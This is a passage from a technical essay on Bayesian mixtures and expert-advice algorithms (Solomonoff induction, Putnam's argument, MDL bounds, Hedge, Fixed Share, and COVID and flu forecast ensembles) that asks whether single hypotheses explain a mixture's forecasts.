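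In the forum discussion *Solomonoff induction on a random string*, one participant considers a similar case in which each roll of a die is recorded as "Off" for a one and "On" for anything else. A good compression scheme shortens such a sequence to about 65% of its length. The shortest programs that reproduce the data consist of a decoder followed by the compressed data. When random bits come after the compressed data, the decoder outputs "On" about five times in six.

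Individual programs fail all three tests as explanations of the forecast, since none agrees with it, each contributes a minute share of it, and deleting any one changes almost nothing. The forecast is roughly even because, among the programs that fit the data, those that continue with a 0 have about as much total weight as those that continue with a 1.

### The same mixture over probabilistic hypotheses

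We can also sort the programs by their code words. Every program that produces output consists of the code word for some machine i, followed by an input p for that machine. If the code word has cᵢ bits, the sum becomes

M(x) = Σᵢ 2^(−cᵢ) × (the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over machine i's minimal inputs p for x) = Σᵢ wᵢλᵢ(x),

where wᵢ = 2^(−cᵢ), and λᵢ(x) is the probability that machine i produces x when we feed it coin tosses. This is again a weighted mixture, but its hypotheses are now probability distributions. The copier's distribution gives every sequence of n bits a probability of 2^(−n), so it is the fair coin. The machine that reads pairs is the coin with a bias of ¾.

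In this form, one hypothesis does forecast one half at every step. The mixture's forecasts are the same as before, because we have only put all the copier's tapes into one group and called that group a hypothesis.

Wood and colleagues prove that the two ways of writing the mixture always go together. The calculation above turns the program form into a mixture of distributions. In the other direction, they start from any mixture of all the distributions that such machines can produce, with weights that a program can approximate from below, and build a universal machine whose program form gives the same probabilities. Earlier work had shown only that the two forms agree up to constant factors. (The proof leaves out the empty sequence, to which the two definitions can give different probabilities.)

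Participants in the forum discussion disagreed about what this equivalence means. One objected that a terabyte of noise would leave the predictor with programs about a terabyte long, when it should need only a few bytes to recognise the data as noise. Others replied that the mixture over distributions does this by giving a high weight to the uniform distribution. Another participant thought the two forms were equivalent for someone who uses the predictions but not for someone who asks how the predictor works. This seems right, because only the mixture over distributions includes the explanation "the data look like fair coin tosses", even though no data could be used to distinguish the two predictors.

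Even in the second form, the forecast does not depend entirely on the fair-coin hypothesis, which agrees with it and may contribute a large share of it. The mixture also contains Laplace's rule, coins with a bias of 0.5001, and countless copies of the fair coin under longer code words. If we deleted every copy of the fair coin, the forecast after many tosses would still be close to one half.

Like the hypotheses, the weights are not fixed. Sterkenburg (2015), in *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability*, replaces the fair coin that fills the tape with any computable random source that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. With a coin that lands on 1 nine times in ten, a ten-bit program of all ones has a weight of about 0.35, while a ten-bit program of all zeros has a weight of 10⁻¹⁰. He proves that, taken over all universal machines, the resulting predictors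 form exactly the same class as those obtained with a fair coin. The same predictor can therefore be described with weights that don't follow program length, although Solomonoff's mixture is often called a formal version of Occam's razor because shorter programs get more weight.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

The fair coin gives the same prediction as the mixture for one bit after one kind of data. A stricter test is whether any single hypothesis matches the mixture's predictions after every possible history.

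The first case is a mixture over all computable measures. A computable measure is a probability distribution over sequences for which a program can calculate the probability of any finite sequence to any accuracy. No computable measure agrees with this mixture everywhere. The proof goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who argued in 1963 that Rudolf Carnap's search for a universal logic of induction could not succeed. Sterkenburg gives the following short version.

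Suppose a computable predictor p made the same forecasts as the mixture. We build a sequence z one bit at a time. At each step we calculate, to within 0.01, the probability p gives to the next bit being 1. If the result is at most 0.5, we make that bit a 1; otherwise, a 0. Either way, p gives the chosen bit a probability of at most 0.51, so it loses at least 0.97 bits at every step, and its total loss grows without limit.

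But the recipe for z is a program, so the set contains a hypothesis that gives z a probability of 1 and has zero loss on it. If that hypothesis has weight w, the mixture's total loss on z is at most log₂(1/w) bits, by the inequality for Bayesian mixtures from the two-coin example. The predictor p's loss on z grows without limit, so p cannot be the mixture.

The argument works against every computable predictor, including each component of the mixture. For each component, there is a computable sequence on which it loses about one bit per step forever, while the mixture's total loss stays finite. A Bayesian mixture still never beats its best component in hindsight on any given sequence, but the best component differs from sequence to sequence.

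It also follows that the mixture over all computable measures isn't computable. The obstacle to building it is that no program can list all the computable measures and nothing else.

### A mixture that belongs to its own class

Solomonoff's M averages over a larger set, the lower semicomputable semimeasures. A semimeasure may give the next 0 and the next 1 probabilities that sum to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the output stops. "Lower semicomputable" means that a program can produce estimates of each probability that never decrease and that approach the correct value, though we may not know how close they are. For example, we can estimate M(x) by running all programs in parallel and adding each program's weight to a running total once it prints x.

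These concessions make the mixture one of the hypotheses that it averages. A program can list all the monotone machines, run them side by side, and add up their rising estimates, each multiplied by its machine's weight. The total rises towards the mixture's probability, so the mixture meets the definition. Putnam's construction no longer works, because it requires knowing which bit has a probability below one half, and an estimate of 0.3 may still rise to 0.9.

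One hypothesis therefore agrees with the mixture exactly, on every sequence. Call its weight w*. By the agreement test it is a perfect explanation of anything the mixture forecasts. Its share, however, is

w*M(x)/M(x) = w*,

whatever x is. No observation ever raises or lowers this hypothesis's weight. And if we delete it, what remains is M − w*M = (1 − w*)M, which is M again once we rescale the weights to sum to their old total. Deleting all its copies under other code words makes no difference either, for the same reason. The hypothesis could replace all the others, but the mixture doesn't need it.

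In *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, Lang answers a reader with a small example. There are two machines, and a third that uses its first input bit to select which of them to imitate, so its distribution is the equal mixture of theirs. Weighting all three machines by one third gives the same mixture as weighting the first two by one half. If the first two are our coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8, the third is their Bayesian mixture.

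The third hypothesis also forecasts heads with a probability of 0.68, but this doesn't explain the mixture's forecast, because the third hypothesis's own forecast comes from the two coins and the toss observed so far. Lang's reader had asked in what relevant sense two sets of weights can differ if they lead to the same predictions. The difference doesn't matter for prediction, but it matters for an explanation that cites weights, because the 0.8 coin has a starting weight of one half under the first description and one third under the second.

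The weights in the full mixture depend just as much on the description. Lang gives each distribution the total weight of all the code words that produce it. Lang also reports an argument by Cole Wyeth, a researcher on Solomonoff induction, that switching to another universal machine can shrink an already small weight by more than any constant factor.

The hypothesis that agrees with the mixture is also no easier to use than the mixture. A forecast is the ratio M(xa)/M(x), and as approximations of the numerator and denominator both rise, the ratio can move in either direction. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in 2015 that no program can approximate the forecasts even from below. Sterkenburg has a simpler proof. If such a program existed, we could use it to construct a sequence of bits. We write ones until the program's estimate for another 1 passes one half, then write a 0 and start again.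 The estimate must eventually pass one half because a sequence that continues with only ones is computable, so the mixture's probability for another 1 converges to one. The result is a computable sequence with infinitely many zeros, each of which the mixture gave a probability below one half. But the mixture's forecasts converge to the correct bits on every computable sequence, so no such program can exist.

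Wood and colleagues show that a predictor can have the mixture's convergence guarantees without being a mixture of this form. Every mixture of this kind loses some probability at each step, because for each n, one of the programs runs the rest of the tape until n bits have appeared and then stops. If we alter the mixture so that the first bit is 0 or 1 with probability exactly one half each, with no loss, the new predictor still dominates every hypothesis. This means that it gives any sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the hypothesis gives it, which is the only property the convergence proofs use. But no choice of positive weights on all the hypotheses produces this predictor.

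### The price of keeping only the best hypothesis

Predicting with a single hypothesis instead of a mixture may make the predictions easier to explain. The natural choice is the hypothesis with the highest score, which is its prior weight multiplied by the probability it gave to the data. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, point out that much of machine learning works roughly this way. Training a neural network with a penalty for complexity is a search for one high-scoring hypothesis, and afterwards only that network makes the predictions.

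They compare this with the full mixture when the set contains the true process. The error at each step is the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability, summed over all possible outcomes. They then add up the expected errors over infinitely many steps. If the true process has weight w, the totals have the following upper bounds. The last column is for w = 2⁻²⁰, the weight of a hypothesis with a 20-bit description, which is shorter than three typed characters.

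| Predictor | Limit on total error | Limit for w = 2⁻²⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | ln(1/w) | 13.9 |
| Best hypothesis for the data plus each possible next outcome, forecasts rescaled to sum to one | 1/w + ln(1/w) | 1,048,590 |
| The same without rescaling | 8/w | 8,388,608 |
| Best hypothesis for the data so far | 21/w | 22,020,096 |

For each possible next outcome, the predictor in the second row finds the highest score that any hypothesis achieves on the data with that outcome added, and makes its forecasts proportional to these scores. The last row is the usual practice of choosing one hypothesis and using its forecast. Its constant comes from adding two distances, squaring the sum to get (2√2 + √3)² ≈ 20.8, and rounding up.

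These totals bound the expected number of bad forecasts, meaning steps at which the predicted probability of an outcome is off by more than 0.1. The bound is 13.9/0.01, or about 1,400, for the mixture and 2.2 billion for the ordinary single-hypothesis predictor.

Poland and Hutter construct a case that comes close to the limit on how bad things could get. It has 2²⁰ hypotheses with equal weights. In the true hypothesis, every bit is a 1. Each of the others has ones up to some turning point and only zeros after it, and no two share the same turning point. At every step until the last turning point has passed, exactly one surviving hypothesis predicts a 0 next, and all the other survivors predict a 1.

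The predictor in the second row compares the best hypothesis on each side, finds a tie, and forecasts one half. It does this for over a million steps, with an error of ½ each time, for a total of about 524,000. The mixture compares the total weight on each side. When k hypotheses remain, it gives the next 0 a probability of 1/k, for an error of 2/k², and its errors over the whole sequence sum to less than 1.3. The hypotheses place the change at different steps, but nearly all of them predict that it won't come next, and a predictor that uses only one hypothesis per outcome loses this information.

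The ordinary predictor does even worse if the weights very slightly favour early turning points. It then always picks the hypothesis that predicts an immediate change, and it is wrong with full confidence more than a million times in a row.

The damage is milder with coins. Suppose the true coin is fair and the false hypotheses have biases of 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, each halving the distance to one half. Poland and Hutter, in *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences*, prove that the total error of a single-hypothesis predictor can still be of the order of 1/w. With equal weights of 2⁻²⁰, it is at least about 12,500, even if we count only the error on one of the two outcomes. But the error at the nth toss shrinks like 1/n, and the total builds up over a number of tosses that has hundreds of thousands of digits. Poland and Hutter consider this tolerable in practice.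 How much the exponential gap between 1/w and ln(1/w) matters therefore depends on whether the errors come close together or are spread thinly over many tosses.

The contrast is greater under log loss. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weights, one that a coin is fair and one that it always lands on 0, and the coin is in fact fair. If the first toss gives a 0, the second hypothesis has the better score. A predictor that adopts it assigns zero probability to a 1 on the next toss, so it has an even chance of an infinite loss. The mixture gives the second hypothesis a weight of 2/3 but still assigns a probability of 1/6 to a 1, so its loss is about 2.6 bits if a 1 comes up.

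Solomonoff wrote in a 1984 note that "best" can refer to two criteria. One picks out the single most probable theory. The other is "minimum expected prediction error", and doing well on it requires using many theories, weighted by their probabilities. His widow, Grace Solomonoff, quotes the note in *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size*.

Grace Solomonoff illustrates the difference with an imaginary meeting between Ray Solomonoff and the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, who measured the complexity of a sequence by the length of its shortest program. Kolmogorov's sequence has one program of 100 bits, so its weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Ray Solomonoff's sequence has no program that short, but it has 2⁵⁰ programs of 110 bits. Their total weight is 2⁵⁰ × 2⁻¹¹⁰ = 2⁻⁶⁰, about a trillion times the weight of Kolmogorov's.

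A language can easily have many programs that do the same thing. A participant in the *Solomonoff induction on a random string* discussion imagined a programming language in which only every tenth bit matters. A program with 100 meaningful bits is then 1,000 bits long, and its weight drops from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. But the other 900 bits can take any values, so there are 2⁹⁰⁰ versions of the program, and their total weight is still 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The mixture's forecast therefore stays the same, whereas a predictor that used only the single shortest program would give that program far less weight.

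When the hypotheses are probabilistic, the mixture M is itself one of the candidates. Poland and Hutter note in the conference version of their work, *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* (2004), that the highest score on any data x is therefore at least w*M(x), where w is the weight assigned to M. The highest score is also at most M(x), so it stays within a constant factor of the mixture's probability. The winning hypothesis can even be the mixture itself, in which case choosing a single hypothesis gives the same predictions as averaging over all of them. By contrast, Péter Gács proved in 1983 that the weight of the shortest deterministic program can fall below M(x) by more than any constant factor.

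Solomonoff didn't think the difference would last forever. He wrote in 1964 that for very long data the mixture usually gives almost all of its weight to the single best way of assigning probabilities. The hypothesis that agrees with the mixture keeps its weight w* on any data, so no other hypothesis can ever get all of the weight.

### What the ideal implies for predictors that can run

Solomonoff called his mixture a "gold standard" for induction, and some researchers now use it to think about why neural networks generalise. Sterkenburg doubts that we can learn much from it about any predictor that a computer can run.

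A user can't wait forever for an estimate to settle and must at some point stop and issue a forecast. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is computable, and Putnam's argument gives a sequence on which it fails. If no program could make that decision, it makes little sense to call the forecasts attainable. Ray Solomonoff liked to reply to such complaints that incomputability is a feature and not a bug, because any computable predictor must ignore some regularities, however much time it has. That is true, but every usable predictor has this limit, and knowing that doesn't help anyone choose between two of them.

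A second difficulty is that there are infinitely many universal machines, and each defines its own mixture. The probabilities that two such mixtures assign to a given sequence can differ by an arbitrarily large factor. Defenders usually reply that the mixtures' forecasts converge as data accumulate. Sterkenburg cites the philosopher Sven Neth (2023), who argues that defenders can't combine this reply with the proposal to use computable approximations, because two approximations need not converge to the same forecasts.

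Sterkenburg argues that it is empty to describe machine learning as gradually approximating Solomonoff's ideal. For any predictor that runs on a computer, we can design a universal machine that, within some limit on program length and running time, imitates only that predictor. The predictor then counts as an approximation to that machine's mixture. If every method approximates the ideal, including the bad ones, this can't explain why a particular method succeeds.

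Lang is more hopeful, though tentative. He would trust the expectations evolution has given us when the history is short, and he thinks approximating the ideal may become more useful as the history grows. Sterkenburg would answer that the theory gives no way to tell which approximations do better at any finite stage, since all of them lose the universal reliability that made the ideal attractive.

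Sterkenburg applies the point to a study by Mingard and colleagues (2025), who drew neural network parameters at random and found that the resulting functions tended to be simple, as measured by a standard compression algorithm. They noted a resemblance to Solomonoff's preference for short programs. Sterkenburg accepts the finding but questions the comparison. A preference for functions that one particular algorithm can compress is one inductive assumption among many, and he thinks the useful question is which kinds of data it suits.

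## Experts whose errors cancel: algorithms that reweight forecasters

The mixtures so far have averaged hypotheses about how the data arise, and a Bayesian mixture of these can never have a lower total log loss than its best component. Research on prediction with expert advice uses other losses and makes no assumption about where the data come from. An expert is anything that issues a forecast every round, such as a person, a program, or the rule "same as last week". Ryabko describes experts as predictors to compare with, none of which has to be right. The forecaster tries to keep its regret relative to the best expert small on every possible sequence of outcomes, so it may still predict badly if all the experts do.

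### Exponential weights

The standard method is called exponential weights, or Hedge. Each of N experts starts with a weight of 1/N. In every round the experts announce numbers x₁, …, x_N, and the forecaster announces their weighted average. When the outcome y arrives, the forecaster updates every weight by the rule

new weight of expert i = old weight × exp(−η(xᵢ − y)²),

and rescales the weights to sum to one. The learning rate η sets how strongly a bad round counts against an expert. The same rule works for other losses if we put them in place of the squared error. For log loss in natural logarithms and η = 1, exp(−loss) is simply the probability that the expert gave to the outcome, so the rule becomes Bayes' rule.

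Mourtada and Maillard (2017), in *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts*, build all their results on a bound for this algorithm, which has a short proof. Consider the curve exp(−ηd²), where d is the error of a forecast. It is shaped like a hill, and near the top, where |d| is at most 1/√(2η), it bends downwards. If no expert is ever off by more than 1, a learning rate of ½ keeps all the forecasts on this part of the hill. There, the height of the curve at the average forecast x̄ is at least the average of the heights at the individual forecasts. With vᵢ for the weights in the current round,

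exp(−½(x̄ − y)²) ≥ Σ vᵢ exp(−½(xᵢ − y)²).

Now let Lᵢ be expert i's total loss so far, and let W = (1/N) Σ exp(−½Lᵢ), the sum of the weights as they would be without any rescaling. W starts at 1, and the right-hand side of the inequality is exactly the factor by which it shrinks in this round. Multiplying the inequalities for all rounds together gives

exp(−½L) ≥ W ≥ (1/N) exp(−½Lᵢ),

where L is the forecaster's total loss. The second step is the one used earlier for Bayesian mixtures, that a sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them. Taking logarithms, we get

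L ≤ Lᵢ + 2 ln N.

With ten experts, the forecaster's total squared loss exceeds that of the best expert by at most 4.6, whether there are a hundred rounds or a million.

The proof also shows why a mixture can beat the best expert in hindsight under squared loss. The first inequality is usually strict when the experts disagree, so L can be far lower than every Lᵢ. Under log loss, that inequality is an equality, so W determines the forecaster's loss exactly, and the loss can't be lower than the best expert's.

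If errors can be as large as D, the learning rate has to be 1/(2D²), and the bound grows to 2D² ln N. *When Lower-Order Terms Dominate* (2025) objects that the forecaster must know D in advance and that one extreme outcome can make the bound useless. The bound also depends on the curvature of the loss. For bounded losses that are merely convex, such as the absolute error, *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) gives a bound of √(T ln N) after T rounds. With ten experts and losses between 0 and 1, this bound is about 152 after 10,000 rounds.

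### Vovk's aggregating algorithm

Vladimir Vovk's aggregating algorithm, from 1990, updates the weights in the same way but doesn't have to announce their average. For each possible outcome y, it first calculates

g(y) = −(1/η) ln Σ vᵢ exp(−η × expert i's loss if y happens).

Let g(y) be the largest loss the forecaster can incur on y without breaking the bound. The algorithm outputs any forecast whose loss is at most g(y) for every y. If such a forecast always exists, the loss is called η-mixable. *Online Aggregation of Probability Forecasts with Confidence* (2021) gives the limits for squared loss on yes-or-no events. The plain average works for learning rates up to ½, and the aggregating algorithm works for rates up to 2. The higher rate lowers the regret bound from 2 ln N to ½ ln N, or from 4.6 to 1.2 for ten experts, and makes the weights adapt faster.

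Suppose two experts with equal weights give rain probabilities of 1 and 0.5. With η = 2, the allowed losses are g(rain) ≈ 0.110 and g(dry) ≈ 0.496. The plain average of 0.75 would lose 0.5625 on a dry day, which exceeds the limit. The forecast ½ + ½(g(dry) − g(rain)) ≈ 0.69 stays within both limits, losing 0.094 if it rains and 0.480 if it doesn't. The algorithm therefore moves the average slightly towards one half, which reduces its loss if the certain expert is wrong. For log loss, this kind of adjustment gains nothing, because more sophisticated combinations don't allow a higher learning rate, as Mourtada and Maillard note.

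### One expert always too high, another always too low

Suppose expert A always forecasts the temperature 1 degree too high and expert B always forecasts it 1 degree too low. Both lose 1 every day, so the forecaster multiplies both weights by the same factor and they stay at one half. The weighted average is exactly right every day. After 100 days, each expert has a total loss of 100 and the forecaster has a total loss of zero, which is a regret of −100.

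This result is fragile. If B is 1.1 degrees too low instead, its daily loss is 1.21 while A's is 1, and the algorithm slowly shifts weight from B to A. With the learning rate that the bound requires, about 0.41, A has 98.7% of the weight after 50 days, and the combined forecast is 0.97 degrees too high. Equal weights would have kept it within 0.05 degrees. Exponential weighting favors experts who are accurate individually, as Bayes' rule did with the two biased coins, but B is useful only because its errors offset A's.

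One remedy is to change how the experts' losses are calculated. *When Lower-Order Terms Dominate* considers a scheme in which expert i's loss is 2xᵢ(x̄ − y). If the combined forecast was too high, experts with high forecasts incur larger losses than those with low ones, and if it was exactly right, every expert's loss is zero. With a small enough learning rate, the weights in our example settle at 0.524 for A and 0.476 for B, where the errors cancel exactly. The guarantee now compares the forecaster with the best fixed combination of experts, but it is generally weaker, with a regret bound that grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

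### Three experts who take turns to err

Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth's Weighted Majority algorithm, from the late 1980s, predicts yes-or-no answers. The forecaster gives the answer whose supporters have more total weight, then multiplies the weight of every expert who was wrong by a number β between 0 and 1.

Suppose A errs in the first round, B in the second, C in the third, and so on in rotation.

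| Round | Weights of A, B, C before the vote | Who errs | Weight for the right answer | Weight for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | A | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | β, 1, 1 | B | 1 + β | 1 |
| 3 | β, β, 1 | C | 2β | 1 |

After the third round all the weights equal β, and the cycle begins again. The vote is right in every round if 2β > 1, which means β must exceed one half. With such a β, the vote makes no errors over 300 rounds, while each expert makes 100. If β is below one half, the vote errs in every third round, as often as each expert, because the penalties leave A and B with less combined weight than C.

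The algorithm's general guarantee is much weaker than this. Whenever the vote errs, at least half the weight belongs to experts who erred, so the total weight falls to at most (1 + β)/2 of what it was. An expert with m errors still has a weight of βᵐ. Comparing the two shows that the number of errors made by the vote is at most

(m ln(1/β) + ln N) / ln(2/(1 + β)).

For β = 0.6, three experts and m = 100, this allows 233 errors. The guarantee also has to cover unlucky patterns, such as A and B erring together, then B and C, then C and A. In this pattern, each expert is wrong two thirds of the time, but the vote is wrong every time, whatever the value of β. So a vote can increase or reduce errors, depending on whether the experts err together or separately.

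### When the best expert changes

In the next example, the experts' errors don't cancel. Expert A always forecasts 1 and expert B always forecasts 0. The outcome is 1 for 50 rounds and then 0 for 50 rounds, so each expert has a total squared loss of 50.

Exponential weighting performs poorly here. After 50 rounds the odds in favour of A are e²⁵, or about 70 billion to one, and B needs all 50 remaining rounds to bring the odds back to even.

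Fixed Share, an algorithm Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth published in 1998, adds a step after the usual update. It takes a fraction α of each expert's weight and divides it equally among the other experts, which keeps any expert's weight from shrinking toward zero. With α = 0.01, B still has 2.5% of the weight after the first 50 rounds, and it overtakes A after seven rounds of the second half.

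| Forecaster (η = ½) | Loss, rounds 1–50 | Loss, rounds 51–100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Expert B | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Exponential weights | 0.5 | 48.0 | 48.5 |
| Weights fixed at one half | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| Fixed Share, α = 0.01 | 0.6 | 5.2 | 5.8 |

Fixed Share is exponential weights applied to a larger set of experts, which contains every sequence that follows either A or B in each round. There are 2¹⁰⁰ of these sequences in our example, but the algorithm only needs to store one weight for A and one for B. A sequence starts with either expert with probability ½, and in each later round it stays with the same expert with probability 0.99 and switches with probability 0.01. The sequence that switches once, after round 50, has a prior weight of ½ × 0.99⁹⁸ × 0.01 and a loss of zero. By the earlier bound, with this prior weight in place of 1/N, the forecaster's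 loss is at most 2 ln(1/weight), or about 12.6.

The forecaster has to choose α, ideally near the true frequency of switches. Mourtada and Maillard avoid this by letting α shrink as 1/t in round t, so the forecaster doesn't need to know the number of rounds or switches in advance. They also allow new experts to join at any time. If an expert skips a round, the algorithm treats it as having made the group's forecast. Real groups of forecasters need these rules because teams start late and miss weeks.

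### Forecast hubs

During the COVID-19 pandemic, dozens of research teams sent weekly forecasts to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined them into a single forecast called an ensemble. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored forecasts of weekly deaths up to four weeks ahead, covering 79 weeks from April 2020 to October 2021. It compared 28 models, including the ensemble and a baseline that carried the latest weekly count forward.

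Each forecast consisted of 23 quantiles, such as the number that deaths had a 90% chance of staying below. The weighted interval score combines the widths of the resulting intervals with penalties for outcomes that fall outside them. If a 50% interval runs from 40 to 60 and the outcome is 30, the width contributes 20 and the penalty 40. Lower scores are better. With the baseline's score set to 1, the ensemble scored 0.61 and the two best individual models scored 0.63 and 0.64. Nine other models did no better than the baseline. Only the ensemble beat the baseline in every location.

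The ensemble almost never made the best forecast of a particular number, and did so less often than any other model, but it was the only one to rank in the top half more than 75% of the time. The individual models did very well in some weeks and very badly in others, so the more consistent ensemble did better over the full 79 weeks.

The ensemble's four-week-ahead forecasts were at their worst in early December 2020, when 15 of the 26 other models beat them. Like the models in general, the ensemble predicted too few deaths when the numbers were rising and too many when they were falling. These shared errors don't cancel, because under absolute error, averaging two forecasts helps only if the outcome lies between them. If both are too low, the error of the average is the average of their errors.

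Later evaluations are mixed. The US CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* reported that the agency's influenza ensemble beat 27 of 28 models, losing only to UMass-flusion. Delphi, a forecasting group that submits its own models, found in its *season summary 2025* that the ensemble came first for COVID but not for flu in the winter of 2024–25. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* tested four ensembles over two flu seasons and found three individual models that beat all of them.

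| Forecasts | Best ensemble | Best individual model |
|---|---|---|
| US COVID deaths, 2020–21 (Cramer and colleagues) | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| US COVID admissions, 2024–25 (Delphi) | 35.2 | 37.8 |
| US flu admissions, 2024–25 (Delphi) | 140.8 | 128.6 |
| US flu admissions, two seasons (*Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*) | 34.4 | 31.9 |

Scores are comparable only within a row. The best individual model changes from season to season and is known only afterwards, so the ensemble can still be a good choice for someone who must choose in advance. Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, found the ensemble among the top forecasts in each of ten seasons, while no type of model was consistently best. In Europe, *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025) reports that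 an ensemble covering 26 countries beat the individual models in most countries and rounds over two winters. However, CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026), which combined 37 forecasts from 29 groups, notes that accuracy had again declined when admissions changed quickly.

Most of these ensembles are not mixtures in the strict sense. The COVID hub at first averaged the models' quantiles, then switched to their median at each quantile level in July 2020. For the earlier pair of bell curves centred on 18 and 21 degrees, averaging the quantiles gives another bell curve of the same width, whereas averaging the probabilities raises the standard deviation from 2 to 2.5. The extra width can improve forecasts. In the comparison over two flu seasons, the ensembles that averaged probabilities scored 34.4 (lower is better), against 37.7 for the median and 39.5 for the average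 of quantiles. Their 95% intervals contained the outcome 96% of the time, while the intervals from the other two methods contained it only about 80% of the time.

The hubs mostly don't weight their experts. In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) tested what would have happened if CDC had. They gave each flu model a weight proportional to exp(−θ × its recent score), the exponential-weights rule, and capped each weight at 30%. The scores came from the last two, four or six weeks, and θ was refit each week to the recent past. Over three seasons, at national and state level, the weighted ensembles beat the plain median in 23 of 36 comparisons.

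But the best version varied by season. Nationally, the weighted average with a two-week window had a score 20% lower than the plain median's in 2024–25, but 2.3 times the median's in 2022–23. The six-week weighted median did better than the plain one in the first two seasons and worse in the third, which had several peaks. Frutos and colleagues suggest that short windows suit volatile seasons because they follow the models that have done well lately. Fixed Share also adapts to changes in which model is best, but a window discards old losses entirely. For now, Frutos and colleagues prefer the unweighted median.

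There is some evidence that errors cancel in practice. Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, studied the UK Health Security Agency's forecasts and found that an ensemble had the best score in 8 of 12 combinations of disease, score and geographical level. They also built every ensemble of three models. The best ones for flu combined two models whose intervals were probably too wide with a third whose intervals were often quite narrow. But the benefit depends on which models are pooled. For national COVID admissions, the agency's ensemble was slightly worse than the average of its individual models on the interval score.

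Another way to use several forecasters is to merge their methods instead of their forecasts. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system in which a language model writes forecasting programs and repeatedly improves them. In a retrospective test on the 2024–25 season, the system scored 26 against 29 for the COVID hub's ensemble. In a three-week comparison, 14 of its strategies beat the ensemble, ten of them hybrids of existing methods. A hybrid is a single program, so someone who wants to explain its forecasts can at least inspect its code.

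### What pointing at an expert explains

In the temperature example, neither expert ever agrees with the combined forecast, and removing either one makes it wrong by a whole degree. In the rotating vote, two of the three experts agree with the result in every round, so we can always name one who gave the same answer. But the pair changes each time, and no expert gives the whole series of answers. If we remove A, the vote is no longer always right, because B and C tie when B errs, and C outvotes B when C errs. Fixed Share's forecasts are easier to explain by single experts. Except for a few rounds at the start of each half, A accounts for the forecasts in the first half and B for those in the second. This explanation leaves out only the reason for the switch.

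Even when an expert's forecast matches the group's, identifying that expert may explain little about the world. The hub's baseline repeats last week's number, and one of Delphi's models looks up what happened in the same weeks of earlier years. Neither includes a theory of how a disease spreads. When an expert sits out a round under the rule described by Mourtada and Maillard, its forecast matches the group's exactly because the algorithm copies the group's forecast in its place.

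Sterkenburg shows that a Bayesian mixture can be read either as weighted hypotheses about the data or as a pool of predictors reweighted by past success. Under log loss, both readings give the same numbers. Under squared loss, the weights are posterior probabilities only if we take each expert to claim that outcomes are normally distributed around its forecast with variance 1/(2η). But the forecaster chose η to get a good bound, not to match the measured spread of outcomes, so there is little reason to treat the weights as posterior probabilities.

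In the rotating vote, each expert errs a third of the time. If each hypothesis is that one particular expert errs independently at that rate, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by (1/3)/(2/3) = ½ after an error. But with β = ½, every third vote is a tie. Avoiding the ties requires a larger β, which would correspond to an expert erring more than a third of the time, and none does.

Someone might reply that the cancelling errors are already a complete explanation, only one about the group. For squared loss there is even an exact formula for it:

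(x̄ − y)² = Σ vᵢ(xᵢ − y)² − Σ vᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)².

The squared error of the average forecast equals the experts' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. In the temperature example, this is 1 − 1 = 0. These two terms fully explain the average's accuracy, so we don't need to attribute it to any single expert. We can also use them to predict what would happen if we removed an expert or if both experts' forecasts became too high.

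This reply seems to explain why the group was accurate. It doesn't explain why the temperature was 19 degrees, which A and B didn't know either. We can see the spread of the forecasts before the outcome, but we can't see the errors until afterward, so the reply supports tomorrow's forecast only if we have reason to think the biases will last. If we do, we can subtract a degree from A's forecast and get a single expert who is always right, though that expert wasn't in the original pool.

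We can only partly explain the hubs' results by cancellation. Cramer and colleagues point out that the hub collected forecasts in real time and ran no experiments in which teams added or removed one feature of a model. Comparing the submitted forecasts can't isolate the effect of any one feature, because the models differ in too many other ways.

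## Regression with a wrong assumption about noise: a good average of bad hypotheses

The two temperature experts were both wrong every day, yet their average had no squared error. A Bayesian mixture of bad hypotheses can also be good, but only by one score. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, built an example, first published in 2014, in which the mixture had a lower total log loss than the best single hypothesis for about 100 observations. The mixture's squared error over those observations was about three times that of the best hypothesis.

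### The data and the hypotheses

Each observation consists of 50 inputs and an outcome y, which the forecaster tries to predict from the inputs. A fair coin decides what kind of observation comes next. On heads, the inputs and the outcome are all exactly zero. On tails, the inputs are independent draws from a standard bell curve, and

y = 0.1(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) + noise,

where the noise is normal with variance 1/20. The other 46 inputs have no effect. Grünwald and van Ommen call the zero points "easy", because they lie exactly on the line that a statistician would hope to find.

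Every hypothesis is an ordinary linear regression,

y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ + noise,

with p between 0 and 50 and normal noise whose variance σ² is the same for all inputs. Each choice of p, coefficients and σ² is one hypothesis. All of them are wrong, because the real noise has variance zero at the easy points and 1/20 at the others.

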